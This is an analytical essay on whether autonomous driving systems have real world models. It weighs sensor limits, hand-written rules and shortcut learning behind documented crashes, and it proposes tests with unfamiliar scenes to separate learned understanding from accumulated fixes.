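Mitchell's recent position is more cautious than her earlier one. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argued that the bizarre errors of language models show that any internal models they have "are not like ours". If the same is true of driving systems, one could contain a good deal of information about objects and still make mistakes that no person would.

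### Errors that began in sensors and rules

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for poor sensing: "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Thirumalai was defending Waymo's design against Tesla's, but his point applies to the Teslas that hit vehicles in glare or dust. Knowing what a vehicle is does not help much if the image does not show one, although a dazzled person would at least know to slow down.

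Hand-written rules explain other errors. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, and Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speeds. Cummings also recognises several causes. In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (2025), she sorted California crashes from 2022 and 2023 into groups that included perception, planning and unexpected actions by other people. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she blamed several crashes on faulty software and warned that code becomes more error-prone as systems grow more complex.

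In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept an explicit record of each object, which is close to what Marcus means by a world model, but the record did not persist. The crash therefore supports his view that a system needs lasting records of things. It does not support the view that such records are missing because developers rely on trained networks, since engineers wrote Uber's faulty record-keeping by hand.

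Critics can answer that engineers write crude rules because perception is weak. Ford would not need its rule if the car could reliably tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge. This answer is good where better software could have made the distinction, but weaker for older radars, which do not measure an object's height.

The critics' argument is strongest for the errors that would have remained even if every rule and sensor had worked perfectly. A trained network probably mislabelled the moon, the Burger King sign and the Coop flags, and Weedman's car stopped for a stop sign that it had recognised correctly.

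### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A person who walks into a glass door knows what a glass door is but did not use that knowledge in time. A driving system's error can have the same explanation. For example, the Tesla that followed a truck loaded with traffic lights detected the truck and the lights but apparently did not identify the lights as cargo.

Mitchell describes an experiment that tested for both possibilities in a small network. Researchers trained the network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using 20 million sequences of legal moves. It received only the names of squares, without the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes on the network's internal activity, and could identify from that activity alone which squares held black pieces, white pieces or nothing. The network therefore contained the position on the board. The researchers also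 altered the activity, which changed the predicted moves, so the network was using the position as well.

A similar experiment on a driving network could examine why it stops for a printed stop sign:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probes find no difference between a printed sign and a real one | The network does not distinguish them |
| Probes find a difference, but altering it does not change the planned path | The network distinguishes them but does not use the difference |
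| Altering the difference changes the path, but the car still stops for the printed sign | The network uses the difference, but other evidence outweighs it |

The first result would be the least certain, because a better probe might find what a simple one missed.

No such experiment on a commercial driving network appears to be public. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, writes that when a car brakes on a clear road, even the engineer testing it may not know whether the car detected a real hazard or malfunctioned.

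The right repair depends on which of the three explanations is correct. If the network cannot distinguish a picture from a sign, it needs different training or better sensors. If it can, engineers may only need to change how later steps use the information.

Good performance is just as hard to interpret. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave turn-by-turn directions in New York City with near-perfect accuracy but had not formed an accurate internal map of the city, a gap that its directions alone would not have revealed.

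### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) takes a position between the critics and the developers. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

They demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would give perfect results:

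- judge by shape;
- count the white pixels, because the moons were smaller;
- judge by position.

The network learned to tell stars from moons by their position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

On this account, the network has learned a real pattern and applies it to new cases, but not as its developers intended. The Mobileye device that accepted road signs projected onto leaves fits well, since it relied on shape alone. The moon error may also fit, if Tesla's network had learned that a yellow disc above the road is a traffic light. The Uber case does not fit, because the rule that discarded an object's history was not learned by a network.

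Geirhos and colleagues agree with the critics that more data rarely removes shortcuts, but they report that changing the data can block a particular one. In Marketplace's *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, Cummings imagined showing a network a million images of stop signs. Suppose that one in 100,000 is only a picture of a sign, on a billboard for instance. The rule "obey every red octagon that reads STOP" is then wrong for 10 of the million images. With ten million images from the same roads, it is wrong for 100, so the error rate stays the same. But if developers add 10,000 billboard images to the original million, the rule is wrong for about 1 per cent of images, and training penalises it about a thousand times as often.

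The network could still learn another shortcut, such as ignoring any stop sign with a person next to it. It would then correctly ignore the sign on Weedman's billboard, but it would also ignore a stop sign held by a road worker, which would be dangerous.

Geirhos and colleagues also propose that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its success, a rule adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals. Their example is rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. The rule is a useful check on developers who take smooth driving as proof of understanding. But critics can't use it to prove that a network lacks understanding, because a network can rely on a shortcut in one situation and on something better in another.

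### Learning about objects from video

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that a network can learn how the world works if it trains on enough driving. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Tech Brew (2026) quotes two supporters of this approach. Carlson said end-to-end AI can help a car handle situations it has never met. Olson said memorising takes hundreds of millions of miles, while learning how people behave and reasoning from that takes far less data.

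The Othello experiment supports part of this argument by showing that a network trained only to predict what comes next can develop an internal model that nobody programmed. Mitchell called it a "fascinating proof of principle" but stressed the gap between a board of 64 squares and the real world. Marcus wrote in 2025 that it was the only solid result of its kind he had seen. Mitchell has since been surprised by how far training on data has gone, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she "never would've dreamed it".

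Brooks scorns attempts to learn world models from video games because a game already contains a coded model of its world, which developers could read or license. His objection does not apply to video of real streets, which have no such code.

Waymo has tried end-to-end systems too. Thirumalai said that "pure" ones could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. He added that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload and try again. His view is worth taking seriously because Waymo had driven 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. But as Axios noted, the standards he wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest record. He did not give error rates for the systems that Waymo rejected, and the developers who claim that their systems reason like humans have not published tests that would show this.

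Waymo's record shows how hard it can be to correct a whole class of errors. *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026) discusses a recall of about 4,000 Waymo cars after some drove into closed parts of freeways. Waymo recorded six cases of cars passing ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven of cars driving between cones in San Francisco in May. In November, it recalled its cars again, partly over closed freeway lanes. The two recalls may concern different faults, but roadworks are common enough that training could have included them.

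### A prediction that separates the two sides

The two sides can agree on every past error and still expect different error rates in future. If driving networks only accumulate corrections, they will make fewer errors in familiar scenes but still make many in unfamiliar ones. If they are learning about objects, they should make fewer errors in both. The invented figures below illustrate the difference.

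| | Errors in familiar scenes | Errors in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1% | 20% |
| Next version, if the critics are right | 0.1% | 20% |
| Next version, if the developers are right | 0.1% | 2% |

On 200 unfamiliar scenes, the next version would make about 40 errors in one case and about 4 in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The scenes should test whether the system identifies objects correctly and keeps track of them. For example, a stop sign might lie in the back of a moving pickup, or a pedestrian carrying a folded tent on one shoulder might walk behind a van and come out with it on the other. Each scene needs a similar-looking counterpart that calls for a different response, such as a worker holding the same stop sign up to traffic. Otherwise a system could pass the test by ignoring every unusual stop sign.

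Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test of this kind. The data must clearly differ from the training data, there must be a well-defined right answer, and most current models must perform poorly. The third condition makes a test informative but could distort a comparison between one network and the next. If researchers keep only the scenes that today's network gets wrong, the next one may score better partly because some of those errors were due to chance. They should therefore choose the scenes before running any network on them.

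It is also hard to know which scenes are unfamiliar to a system. Mitchell made this point about language models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Tesla's latest system learned partly from millions of internet videos, which may well include a stop sign in a pickup truck. The most reliable method is to stage new scenes after the developer has finalized the version to be tested, and to replace them for each later version.

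Tests of object understanding also need controls. Mitchell described an AI system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers. The equivalent check for a car is to edit the stop sign out of the video. If the planned path stays the same, the network was responding to something else. Attentive human drivers should watch the same video, since some scenes may confuse people too.

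A fix that passes such a test would show understanding in some senses of the word. If a car ignores printed stop signs on vans, shirts and posters it has never encountered, and still obeys a worker's sign, it has learned a distinction that people also make. It would learn nothing about billboards from a map entry that made it ignore one of them. Mitchell mentions a philosopher who listed 25 types of understanding, and suggests that deep understanding may mean succeeding along many dimensions. The car might still be unable to explain what a billboard is for. Mitchell would count that against it, but it matters little for braking.

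### When an odd error matters

Another reply is that passengers need a car to be safe, whether or not it understands anything. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in The New York Times and noted that more than 39,000 Americans had died in vehicle crashes the previous year. Schneier wrote that the article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it. But the neurosurgeon's argument depends on the number of injuries, not on what the software understands.

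On this view, an error's importance is its frequency multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a car stops for a printed sign once in 100,000 miles, and one such stop in 1,000 injures someone. These stops would cause one injury per 100 million miles, however foolish each one looks. An ordinary error, such as braking slightly late, could do far more harm without attracting any attention.

Simple perception has already saved lives. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the AI researcher Yann LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, which uses trained networks, with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. This reduction can be explained without assuming that the networks understand what a car is.

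The evidence for robotaxis is promising but incomplete. *Waymo Already Won* (Wellborn, 2026) repeats Waymo's figure of roughly 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, over 127 million miles. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, with 39,000 deaths, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would bring about 2.4 deaths, and cars as dangerous as average would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of causing none.

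An average can also hide errors that many cars make at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo. Requests for confirmation may be rare on a normal day, but they piled up during the power cut, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

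Safety records do not make understanding irrelevant, because they only measure how a car performs in conditions where it has already driven. A company that moves into snowy cities or changes its software has to estimate how the car will perform in conditions its record does not cover. A test with unfamiliar scenes would help with that estimate, whatever people call the ability it measures.

### Whether driving needs general intelligence

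Safe driving may not require general intelligence, even if anything can turn up on a road. A driving system could have a good model of roads and traffic without being able to write a contract or diagnose an illness. Marcus's views suggest that general intelligence may be necessary. He thinks driving requires reasoning about new situations, and Marketplace (2025) reports that he considers world models key to artificial general intelligence.

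Brooks, though a critic, gives the strongest answer. He predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, but he also writes that Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding". He evidently does not think a successful robotaxi has to wait for general intelligence. A company can limit where its cars drive, map the streets, add sensors and have the car stop when its software has low confidence.

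Brooks and Cummings both stress that today's robotaxis also depend on remote staff, who supply general intelligence when the software gets stuck. The software then only has to detect when it needs help, which is a narrower ability, but it sometimes fails to do so. Nothing in Waymo's accounts suggests that its cars requested help before they hit the towed pickup or the utility pole.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis become profitable. That rate would also help show how much of the driving still depends on human judgement, but the companies do not publish it.
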